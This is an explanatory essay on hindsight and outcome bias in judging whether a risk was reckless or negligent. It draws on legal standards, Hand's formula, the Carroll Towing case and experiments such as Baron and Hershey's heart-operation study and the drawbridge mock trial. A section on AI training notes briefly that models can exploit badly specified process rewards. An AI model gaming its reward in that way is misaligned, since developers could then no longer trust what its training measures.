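# Hindsight and outcome bias in judging whether a risk was reckless

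## Reckless risk-taking, good and bad outcomes, and the two biases

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are two errors people make when they judge a risky decision after learning how it ended. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2022) describe two drivers, Frank and Su, who drive to work rested, alert and within the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su reaches the office without incident. Both took the ordinary risk of driving, and both had the same information. Yet when separate groups each hear about only one driver, the group judging Frank tends to assign more blame.

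Jurors in a malpractice suit, accident investigators, managers reviewing a colleague's decision and people who score the conduct of AI systems all face a version of this problem, because they almost always know the result before they start. They often have to judge whether someone was reckless, which is a question about a decision made before the result was known.

### Recklessness and negligence in law

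The standard American definitions of recklessness and negligence come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute drafted and many US states have borrowed from. Under the Code, a person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", if doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the same situation. A person acts negligently if they were unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it, and their failure to notice was a gross deviation from reasonable care.

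Both definitions concern the risk as it stood at the time. The jury has to consider the nature and purpose of the conduct and "the circumstances known to him", and a person cannot know before acting whether harm will follow. The harm can determine which offence a prosecutor charges, since manslaughter requires a death, but proving the death does not prove that the defendant's state of mind was reckless.

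Taking a large, known risk is reckless only if the risk is also unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* reproduces the Code drafters' example of a surgeon who operates knowing that the operation will very likely kill the patient, but who reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. Even if the patient dies, the operation was not reckless. The drafters also conceded that the jury must make a value judgment however the law is worded. After weighing everything, jurors have to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation, which leaves plenty of room for their knowledge of the harm to influence them.

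### Learned Hand's formula

Civil courts work with a lower standard, negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The best-known attempt to express it in numbers is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge, the Anna C, broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. It sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, its attendant, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barge broke loose, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call for help.

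Should her owner have kept him there? Hand reasoned that the answer depends on three quantities: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner owes the precaution when

B < P × L.

P rises when a storm threatens or when the harbour is crowded. B is not zero, because a bargee "must go ashore at times". In this case, with barges constantly moving in and out, the court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. It did not decide whether the same applied at night.

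In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) wrote a mock trial about a city that can pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator who would prevent a winter flood. A flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the break-even probability is 10% a year. If the chance of a flood is 5%, the expected loss is $50,000 and the city may reasonably decline to hire the operator. If the chance is 15%, the expected loss is $150,000 and the city ought to hire the operator.

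The P in this calculation is the ex ante probability, meaning how likely the flood was given what the city could have known before deciding. A juror who has heard about the flood can give only an ex post probability, which is an estimate of the same quantity by someone who knows the result. The two should match. If they don't, the difference alone can change the verdict, because both sides in the mock trial agree about the costs. A juror whose estimate rises from 5% to 15% would judge a reasonable decision to be negligent.

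Hand's formula gives a rough sense of what "unjustifiable" means, though it is not a test of recklessness and is awkward to apply when L is a human life that someone has to price. By this measure, a city that declines a flood precaution costing twice the expected damage has not taken an unjustifiable risk, even if a flood comes that winter.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is an error in judging probability. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He gave people a scenario, told them how it ended, and asked what probability people who didn't know the ending would assign to it. Their guesses were higher than the probabilities those people actually assigned.

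Outcome bias is an error in judging the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated it from hindsight bias by telling participants the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician goes ahead, and the man recovers in one version and dies in the other. Participants rated the decision, specifically the thinking behind it, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although both versions gave the same 8% risk of death.

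Either error can occur without the other. A juror who hears of the death might decide that the risk must have been about 30%, and that this was too high a risk to take for five more years. This juror shows only hindsight bias, because the estimate is wrong but the judgment based on it is defensible. A second juror might accept the 8% figure and agree that the operation was worth it at those odds, but still rate the physician lower because the patient died, which is only outcome bias. Giving jurors the correct figure would help the first and might not help the second. Hindsight bias can also occur when there is no decision to rate, as when people insist after an election that they could see the result coming.

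Baron and Hershey point out that the two biases often work together. News of the death raises the judged probability of death, which lowers the rating of the decision, and it also lowers the rating directly. They suggest that one reason for the direct effect is that people carry over a generally useful rule, "judge decisions by their results", to cases where it no longer applies.

Experiments measure the outcome effect, a neutral term for the difference between how people judge a decision after a bad outcome and how they judge the same decision after a neutral or good one. The effect is not necessarily an error, because a judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew may be able to learn something from the result.

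### Four combinations of decision and outcome

Frank and Su both drove sensibly. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a reckless driver who has drunk too much and swerves onto the pavement, where there either are or are not pedestrians in the way. Together with Frank and Su, the two versions of Nagel's case cover every combination of sound or reckless decision with good or bad outcome.

| | Ends well | Ends badly |
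|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | Su reaches the office. Nobody blames her, and nobody should. | Frank kills a child. People tend to judge him too harshly. |
| **Reckless decision** | The drunk driver swerves onto an empty pavement. People tend to judge him too leniently. | The drunk driver kills pedestrians. People condemn him, and they are right to. |

Someone who judged decisions only by their outcomes would be right in two of the four cases, but would misjudge the sound decision that ends badly and the reckless decision that ends well.

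Good decisions that end badly are not rare. If surgeons perform 100 operations like the one in Baron and Hershey's case, about eight patients will die, although the decision to operate was equally good in all 100. Reckless decisions that end well may be far more common. If a certain kind of drunken journey injures someone once in 1,000 trips, the other 999 trips are just as reckless even though nobody is hurt. Reckless decisions that end well also attract much less scrutiny. Baron and Hershey remark that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turn out well.

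Philosophers discuss the two drunk drivers under the heading of moral luck, a term that Bernard Williams introduced and Nagel took up in reply to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states the principle that we are open to moral assessment only so far as the thing assessed depends on factors under our control. Yet in practice people blame the driver who kills much more than the one who does not, though neither controlled who was on the pavement. Nagel thought this conflict had no satisfactory solution. A finding of recklessness can leave much of it unresolved. Nagel writes of the lucky driver that "his recklessness is exactly the same", and some philosophers hold that the driver who kills is to blame for more things, but is not blameworthy to a higher degree.

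### How AI systems learn from ratings and rewards

Developers also use verdicts on an AI system's decisions to change how the system behaves. The general method is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, each attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

In one common version, the scores start with people, known as raters, who compare two responses from a language model and pick the better one. Collecting a human opinion on every response would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response the raters would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the reward model then gives any new text a single number for its quality. The developers use that number to improve the original model in small steps. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026)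 notes that they can repeat the cycle, collecting new human comparisons to refine the reward model. If raters habitually mark down sound decisions that ended badly, the reward model can learn to do the same and pass the habit on to the language model.

Leading companies still use human raters. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the workers it engages through outside platforms. Developers also use language-model judges, which score behaviour in place of a person.

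Other rewards need no opinion about quality, only a check on how the attempt ended. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if a verifier finds the final answer correct and 0 if it does not. A process reward is instead a sum,

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where each r is the score for one of the T steps in the reasoning, given what came before it. The outcome reward is cheap wherever answers are easy to check, as in mathematics or coding, but it carries no information about which step caused a success or a failure.

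Outcome-based training also rewards luck. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes this for verifiers, the models that learn to tell good solutions from bad ones. If the reasoning in a solution is flawed but the final answer happens to be right, outcome-based training rewards the verifier for approving it. The flawed solution belongs in the same cell of the table as the drunk driver on the empty pavement. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues also trained reward models on solutions in which people had checked each step. When choosing the best of 500 candidate solutions to a problem, these models did better than those trained on outcomes, whatever the amount of training data.

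Process rewards have drawbacks too. People have to write or check the step-by-step scores, and a model can more easily exploit a badly specified score. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that step-level feedback can produce needlessly long chains of reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues proposed, as a rule of thumb, rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists and rewarding the process otherwise. By that rule, most risky decisions call for process rewards, since a single good outcome is a poor measure of whether the risk was worth taking.

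### Experiment designs and effect size

Whether people judge Frank and Su differently depends a good deal on the study's design. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one version of the case, and the researcher compares group averages. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every version. Participants judge Frank clearly more harshly in between-subjects studies, but Kneer and Skoczeń report from earlier work that the vast majority judge the two drivers identically when they see both. Kneer and Skoczeń take this contrast as evidence that the outcome effect is largely a mistake, because people mostly stop showing it once they can reflect on whether the outcome should count. Real cases resemble the between-subjects design, since the jury at Frank's trial never hears about Su.

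Within-subjects studies can detect small differences with few participants, but participants may remember their earlier answers. Baron and Hershey used this design with 20 students and placed matching cases as far apart as they could, yet many of the students said they had remembered their earlier answers and repeated them regardless of the outcome. This reduces the measured effect. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), using a between-subjects design with 692 people instead.

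Kneer and Skoczeń asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, statements based on the legal definitions of recklessness and negligence. The recklessness statement was that the person "was aware of a substantial risk", and the negligence statement was that she "should have been aware" of one. Neither statement mentions whether the risk was unjustifiable, so a high score on the first shows that participants thought she was aware of the risk, which is only part of recklessness.

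Because studies use different scales, researchers often report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). In the heart operation example, the two average ratings, 0.85 and −0.05, differ by 0.90. The standard deviations were 1.62 and 1.77, or about 1.70 when pooled, so d is 0.90 / 1.70, roughly 0.53. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.53 means that about 70% of the ratings given after a success are higher than the average rating given after a death.

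## How much worse the same decision is judged when harm follows

Learning that an event happened raises people's estimates of how likely it was, often by about ten percentage points. In the best-known experiments, people who learned that a patient had died rated the decision to operate lower by roughly half to a full standard deviation. Verdicts can change even more, because a small shift in an estimate may move it past a legal threshold. Blame usually changes less, while punishment can change far more.

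### Estimates of probability

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about. One account described the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814, and offered four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence reporting one of the endings as fact, a different one for each group, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the account.

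| Ending | Average estimate without a reported result | Average estimate after reading that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six such tests with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons like the ones in the table. The estimate rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average and by 23.4 at most. Being told that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average, and had the greatest effect on endings that had seemed unlikely. This matters for judging risk because most accidents seem unlikely beforehand. Doubling the odds of a 5% risk raises it to about 9.5%.

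The false reports raised estimates too, so the participants were not simply recognising clues that had pointed to the real ending. The outcome they believed also affected how relevant they judged the evidence to be. The account said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Participants who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of this sentence at 5.78 out of 7 on average, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

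Fischhoff accepted that some increase could be reasonable. Someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars and then hears that they won a fifth should think them more likely to win the next. But in a second experiment, 80 students had to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, which is close to what a judge asks of a juror. They still overestimated the probability they would have given the reported ending.

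In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated this second experiment with 890 people and found an effect size of 0.60. They also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977) with 608 people and found an effect size of 0.40.

Other replications have failed, and FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research, lists two in its entry on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgments made with and without the result, and Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, concluded that Fischhoff's experiment has low replicability. A non-significant result can mean there is no effect or the sample was too small to detect one. The wider literature suggests a real but modest effect. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004), Guilbault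 and colleagues pooled 95 studies and found an average effect size of 0.39.

### Ratings of medical decisions and gambles

Fischhoff's participants estimated probabilities, while Baron and Hershey ran five experiments on how people judge decisions. The heart operation was one of 15 cases in the first experiment, which included seven pairs that differed only in the outcome. On the scale from −3 to 3, the 20 students rated the successful decisions 0.70 points higher on average. They rated the successful decision higher in 44% of the comparisons, the unsuccessful one higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest.

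Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account when rating the decisions. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, and all four had done the same.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed, and so taken a death as a sign that the physician had missed something. In one check of this, Baron and Hershey had the patient make the decision instead of the physician, and the gap shrank from 0.80 to 0.48. They also had 40 other students rate decisions about simple gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average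 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

The students even took account of outcomes that never happened. If the man took the $200 and found out that the gamble would have paid nothing, they rated his decision 15.1. If he took the $200 and found out that he would have won $300, they rated it 9.3.

In another experiment, 29 students rated physicians who made the decision but left the procedure to hospital staff. The students knew that the physicians had no further relevant information. Baron and Hershey left out the ratings of anyone who thought that outcomes should count. The remaining students still rated the successful decisions higher, and they predicted that the physicians who made them would be slightly more competent in future, by 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

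Baron and Hershey suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. To test this, they asked 41 students how important various arguments were. After good outcomes, the students gave more weight to the arguments in favour of a physician's decision to operate. The pattern did not appear for patients' decisions or for decisions about medical tests, although the outcome affected ratings of those decisions too. Attention can therefore be only part of the explanation.

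The last experiment used a between-subjects design with 111 members of Baron's class on thinking and decision making. Each imagined that another student had chosen which of two card decks to draw from, and that a red card would win $20 for both of them. One deck was ordinary, half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix of colors. The other student drew once from each deck and either won both times or lost both times. The participants then said whether they would let this student choose for them again, and how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to do so.

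When the student started with the mystery deck, the losing student had chosen better. The winner drew a red card, which suggested that the mystery deck held more red than black and was a reason to stay with it, but switched to the ordinary deck. The loser drew a black card and was right to switch. Yet after the wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose and 1 became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. The rest, about half, did not change their minds.

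Aiyer and colleagues tested only the heart operation, but with 692 people recruited online. Participants could continue only after correctly answering four questions, including one about the 8% death rate, so lower ratings could not have come from missing or forgetting the odds.

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
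| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

For the same cases, the effect sizes in the 1988 experiment were 0.53 and 0.21. The larger figures are probably partly due to the between-subjects design, though the two kinds of effect size are not strictly comparable. Even after a failed operation, the average rating was on the positive side of the scale, so the typical participant thought less of the decision but did not condemn it. Ratings also varied more after a failure (standard deviation 1.47) than after a success (0.81). The experiment had no version without an outcome, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is credit for success and how much is blame for failure.

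Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought that the outcome should count. Only 44 people said that it definitely or probably should not. The effect size among them was still 0.64, though the estimate is rough because the group was so small (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). A reviewer therefore cannot assume that colleagues agree that outcomes should not count, and even those who do agree may still let outcomes affect their judgments.

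### The drawbridge trial

Kamin and Rachlinski studied findings of liability, which have consequences that a rating on a scale may not. They recruited 76 Stanford undergraduates, and each heard one version of a half-hour recording, accompanied by slides of the characters. In the foresight version, 25 students sat on a planning committee in Duluth and decided whether the city should pay someone to operate a new drawbridge through the winter. In the hindsight version, 51 students acted as jurors and were told that the city had not hired the operator. During a sudden thaw in March, a barge broke loose and lodged under the bridge with chunks of ice. The river flooded a bakery, which sued.

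The six witnesses gave practically the same evidence in both settings. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. The current dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector remembered it happening four or five times in 40 years but could not name the occasions. In a memorandum, the city's disaster commission warned that ice or debris could dam the river under the bridge and recommended that the city consider a winter operator.

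A careful person could use this evidence to defend a range of probabilities. Dangerous water levels had occurred in about 8% of years and loose boats in perhaps 11%. Multiplying the two gives about 1%, but a thaw makes both more likely, and ice could block the river without a boat. Knowing that the flood happened could therefore influence someone's estimate.

Both groups had to apply the break-even figure from Hand's formula, a 10% chance each year of a preventable flood. The judge told the jurors to use the information available when the city made its decision, "not as of now".

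In foresight, six of the 25 students acting as committee members (24%) voted to hire the operator. In hindsight, 29 of the 51 jurors (56.9%) found the city negligent for not hiring one. Some jurors heard instructions meant to counter hindsight, but their verdicts were almost the same as the others'. The size of the 33-point gap is uncertain because there were so few participants, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 54 points.

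The probability estimates changed much less than the verdicts. The published averages imply an overall mean of about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight. This four-point difference, which would be minor in most contexts, mattered here because the 10% threshold lay between the two means.

Kamin and Rachlinski noticed that knowing about the flood made little difference to these estimates among students who reached the same decision. Students who wanted the operator gave an average of 15.9% in foresight, and those who held the city liable gave 17.8% in hindsight. Students who took the city's side gave 7.0% in foresight and 6.5% in hindsight. Neither difference was significant. Many students also chose round numbers on either side of the threshold, with 14 answering 5% and 11 answering 15%.

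The students may have first judged whether the flood was more or less likely than 10%, then picked a number on that side. Or they may have first decided whether the city was liable, then picked a number to fit the verdict. Kamin and Rachlinski conceded that their data could not rule out the second possibility, though they saw no reason to think that the clustering of estimates changed how hindsight affected the verdicts. If the verdict did come first, the experiment is better evidence of outcome bias than of hindsight bias, because news of the flood would have changed the verdict directly and the students would have chosen the probability afterwards to justify it.

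The two settings also differed in more than knowledge of the flood. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, encourages people to assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski did not tell the jurors that the burden of proof lies with the plaintiff, and they acknowledged that this may have enlarged the gap. The students decided alone, without deliberating as a real jury would. The committee members may have been the ones in error, if people underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. Even so, the legal standard is what looked reasonable before the accident, and most of the people who judged from that position declined to pay for the operator.

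### Judges and physicians

Knowing the outcome affects judges as well as students, even though judges have practice in disregarding things they know. In an experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016), summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, 84 German judges recruited at training courses read the same criminal case, but only some learned what harm had followed. The judges who knew of the harm rated it as more foreseeable and were more likely to find the defendant negligent. The difference in foreseeability ratings accounted for the difference in negligence findings.

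These judges were 31 years old on average and had between one and eight years of trial experience. Oeberst and Goeckenjan described the earlier evidence on judges as "sparse and mixed", unlike the fairly consistent results for students and potential jurors. Their own judges showed no significant effect on one question, which asked whether harm of some general kind had been foreseeable. The researchers were wary of concluding that the judges had avoided the bias here, because those who knew the result may have had that particular harm in mind while the others had to guess what the question meant.

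An older study of American judges also found hindsight bias. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich described an appealed case to 167 federal magistrate judges, gave each judge one of three possible rulings as the actual result, and asked which of the three had been the most likely. The judges tended to choose the ruling they had been given.

Physicians who review each other's work judge the same care much more harshly when the patient's injury is permanent. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases where an anaesthetic had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the proportion of reviewers who called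 the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When they made the opposite change, it rose by 28 points. The severity of the injury made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 cases.

Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons appraising operations, physicians assessing a diagnosis and nurses evaluating employees. Experience may still help, since Aiyer and colleagues report that Liaw and colleagues (2019) found weaker outcome bias among more senior people. But Aiyer and colleagues also report that Fan and colleagues (2021) found stronger outcome bias when people had their professional identity in mind.

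Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that legal training does not solve the problem because hindsight bias comes from effortful reasoning about causes. People who want to explain an event look for the facts that led to it and give little weight to facts that pointed elsewhere. The bias does not appear when they lack the mental capacity to do this. A judge or medical reviewer who carefully reconstructs how the harm happened may therefore become more convinced that anyone could have foreseen it.

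### Blame, punishment and a failed replication

Some researchers think that the literature overstates how much outcomes matter. Nobes and Martin (2022), in *They Should Have Known Better*, point out that many experiments do not mention how careful the person was. Participants may then assume that a person who caused serious harm was careless. In that case, a judgment that seems to depend on the outcome would depend on assumed negligence.

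Nobes and Martin tested this with a story from Martin and Cushman (2016). A woman named Cynthia drives through a large pile of leaves at her younger brother's request. In one version the pile hides sticks, and in the other it hides two children, who die. Nobes and Martin wrote four variants of each version. One said nothing about how careful Cynthia was, and the others described her as not negligent, negligent or reckless. Each of 343 participants read a single story and rated Cynthia's negligence, her blameworthiness and the punishment she deserved, from 0 to 10. A second study with 341 people dropped the reckless variant.

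Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, did something similar using a story in which a man comes home early, hears noises upstairs and kills the person he finds there, who is either a burglar or his daughter's boyfriend. The weapon is either a gun or a baseball bat. The following figures are approximate effect sizes calculated from the published statistics for these experiments.

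| What participants rated | Leaf pile, Study 1 | Leaf pile, Study 2 | Intruder, Experiment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Blame | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Punishment | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

In the first leaf-pile study, the children's deaths raised blame by only 0.94 points out of 10, far less than describing Cynthia as careless rather than careful did. When Nobes and Martin controlled for how negligent participants thought she was and how far they thought she had caused the result, the effect of the deaths on blame fell to 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the intruder experiment, too, perceived negligence accounted for the higher blame when the victim was the boyfriend. People evidently base blame largely on conduct, not simply on involvement in a tragedy.

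But the participants may still have misjudged negligence. They rated Cynthia as more negligent when the children died, even though most of them had read a description of how careful she was. In the first study, this gap did not depend significantly on which description they had read. If knowing the outcome distorts ratings of negligence, and those ratings determine blame, holding negligence constant removes from the analysis the error that a court should worry about. Nobes and colleagues leave open whether the higher ratings reflect hindsight bias or a reasonable change of mind in response to new information.

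Researchers also disagree about whether people judge blame or negligence first. Alicke and colleagues argue that people react to the outcome with blame, then rate the person as negligent to justify it. Nobes and Martin reply that the description of Cynthia's driving, which the outcome could not have influenced, affected negligence ratings much more than the outcome did. This is good evidence that perceived negligence is not merely an excuse for blame. But the outcome also had its own effect on the ratings, so people may still use negligence partly to justify blame.

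The outcome strongly affects how severely people would punish the same decision. When the story gave no information about Cynthia's care, 30 of 40 participants would have jailed her for at least a year if the children died. If she hit only sticks, 36 of 42 would not have punished her at all. The effect was smaller in the intruder experiment, perhaps because somebody died in both versions. In a second experiment with 241 people, Nobes and colleagues compared a version in which a friend died with one in which a burglar escaped unharmed, and found a strong direct effect of the outcome on punishment. People who punish more harshly after a death are not necessarily misjudging the decision, because the law also often sets heavier penalties for conduct that kills.

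Averages over many experiments also suggest that the severity of an outcome has a modest effect on blame. Nobes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Robbennolt (2000), which found a correlation of 0.17 between severity and blame, and of 0.08 between severity and responsibility. If the groups are of equal size, these correspond to effect sizes of about 0.35 and 0.16. The effect size of 1.10 for the physician in the heart operation is therefore unusually large and a poor guide to other cases.

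At least one well-known finding has also failed to replicate. In *Nameless + harmless = blameless*, Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010) argued that people judge the same behaviour as less ethical when it happens to cause harm, especially if they can identify the victim. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), including Bazerman, repeated one of the studies in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, but their main preregistered analysis did not reproduce the original result. This weakens the case that chance outcomes change ratings of how ethical an action was. It has less bearing on the heart operation, where the question was whether the decision was correct and a much larger experiment confirmed the original finding.

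### How far the results apply to recklessness

Hardly any of these participants had to decide whether someone was reckless. Fischhoff's students estimated probabilities, Baron and Hershey's rated the quality of decisions, and the mock jurors and German judges judged negligence. None of these tasks covers every element of recklessness.

The heart operation study bears most directly on whether a risk was justifiable. The physician knew the death rate was 8%, so the only open question was whether the benefit was worth the danger, and people answered it differently depending on whether the patient lived. The drawbridge trial bears on whether a risk was substantial, because knowing about the flood raised estimates of its probability. The city also had a written warning from its own disaster commission, so a plaintiff could have tried to argue that it knew of the risk and ignored it. But the jurors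 had to decide only whether the flood's probability exceeded 10%, and a city can fail that test without having been reckless.

Nobes and Martin described Cynthia as reckless in some of their stories and as negligent in others, using wording based on the Model Penal Code. Participants' ratings of negligence, blame and punishment did not differ significantly between the negligent and the reckless driver, so the researchers dropped the reckless version from their second study. The outcome made a much larger difference. Of the 84 participants who read about a negligent or reckless Cynthia who hit only sticks, four would have sent her to jail, compared with 71 of the 89 who read that she had killed the children.

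Nobes and Martin asked participants about negligence, causation and intention, but not about whether Cynthia had been aware of the danger. These ratings are therefore weak evidence on whether knowing of the deaths made participants more likely to think she had been aware of it.

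## How knowing of the harm leads to a finding of recklessness

Once hindsight has raised people's estimates of how likely a harm was, they tend to conclude that the person who took the risk should have known about it, and they blame that person more. The evidence for this sequence is fairly good, but concluding that someone should have known about a risk is a judgment of negligence. Recklessness requires that the person was actually aware of the risk, and ratings of awareness usually change less when people learn of the harm.

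### The farmer who skipped the flood protection

For their first experiment, Kneer and Skoczeń wrote a story about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river during the harvest. The river flooded two years ago. She has taken precautions since then, but the river has not flooded again. This year she believes there will be no flood, and she spends the money for precautions on refurbishing the workers' kitchens instead.

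In one version, the river stays low all season and the workers are happy with their kitchens. In the other, a downpour floods the houses within hours, severely injuring several workers and killing one worker and his two children. Each of 169 participants in the United States read one version and answered six questions.

| What participants rated | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|
| How likely a flood was, from an objective point of view | 0.66 |
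| Whether Ms Russel had good reasons to believe there would be no flood | 0.78 |
| Whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk (negligence) | 0.61 |
| Whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness) | 0.33 |
| How blameworthy she was | 0.70 |
| How much punishment she deserved | 1.18 |

The question about good reasons measures subjective probability, meaning how likely a flood should have seemed to Ms Russel. Participants who read about the deaths thought she had weaker reasons to expect a safe year.

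Recklessness ratings changed least. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 63% of the awareness ratings given after the deaths were above the other group's average, compared with 73% of the negligence ratings and 88% of the punishment ratings. These figures are rough because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.63 for recklessness and from 0.30 to 0.92 for negligence, so the true difference between the two effects could be small.

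The endings also differed in ways other than the harm. The fatal version described a downpour "that nobody saw coming", which suggested that Ms Russel could not have known and probably made the effects smaller. The happy version mentioned the low river and the grateful workers, which gave participants extra reasons to approve of her decision and probably made the effects larger.

### From probability to blame

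Kneer and Skoczeń used mediation analysis to estimate how the deaths led to more blame. This statistical method estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose the deaths raise blame by 2 points and the perceived likelihood of a flood by 1 point. Suppose also that, among people who read the same ending, each extra point of likelihood goes with 1.5 extra points of blame. Then 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 points of the increase in blame pass through likelihood. The other 0.5 points are called the direct effect, which means only that none of the ratings in the analysis explains them.

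In the flood story, knowing of the deaths increased blame through its effect on ratings of subjective probability and negligence. Participants who knew of the deaths thought that Ms Russel had weaker grounds for expecting no flood. Those who thought this were more likely to say that she should have been aware of the risk, and they blamed her more. Once the analysis controlled for the other ratings, knowing of the deaths had no significant direct effect on blame. Ratings of recklessness did not explain a significant part of the increase in blame.

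In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) had already found a similar pattern with other stories. In one, a mother is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one version he drowns, and in the other he is still standing there when she returns. Among 566 participants, those who read that he drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, and the others put it at 47%. Those who read that he drowned also rated the mother as more negligent, and the difference in probability accounted for nearly all of this increase. The higher negligence ratings partly explained why they judged her behaviour as more wrong.

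In their other story, a toymaker changes to a paint supplier that has had problems with lead. He believes the supplier has solved them and does not test the paint. Three children die of lead poisoning in one version, and in the other the paint is safe. Here, probability and negligence explained the effect on both wrongness and blame well enough that no significant direct effect remained.

Mediation analysis cannot prove that the steps happen in this order. The researchers randomly assigned only the ending, so participants might have chosen a probability to match their verdict, which is also a problem with the drawbridge trial. A later experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń provides better evidence. When an expert witness put the chance of a flood at 5%, negligence ratings no longer differed significantly between endings, and the effect on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.38. This suggests that perceived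 probability causes some of the blame.

### Punishment and Cushman's two processes

Punishment depends much more directly on the outcome. In the flood story, about two thirds of the outcome's effect on punishment was direct. Kneer and Skoczeń then repeated the experiment with a story about John, who tests a newly repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a usually deserted highway. He either meets no other cars or hits one and injures its driver. This time about three quarters of the effect was direct.

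*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) offers an explanation. Cushman gave people short stories that varied in whether someone believed an action would cause harm, whether they wanted it to, and whether it did. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She may or may not expect the heat to burn her partner's hand, and she may or may not want it to. The partner either is burned or happens to let go in time. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained.

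| What participants rated | Belief | Desire | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

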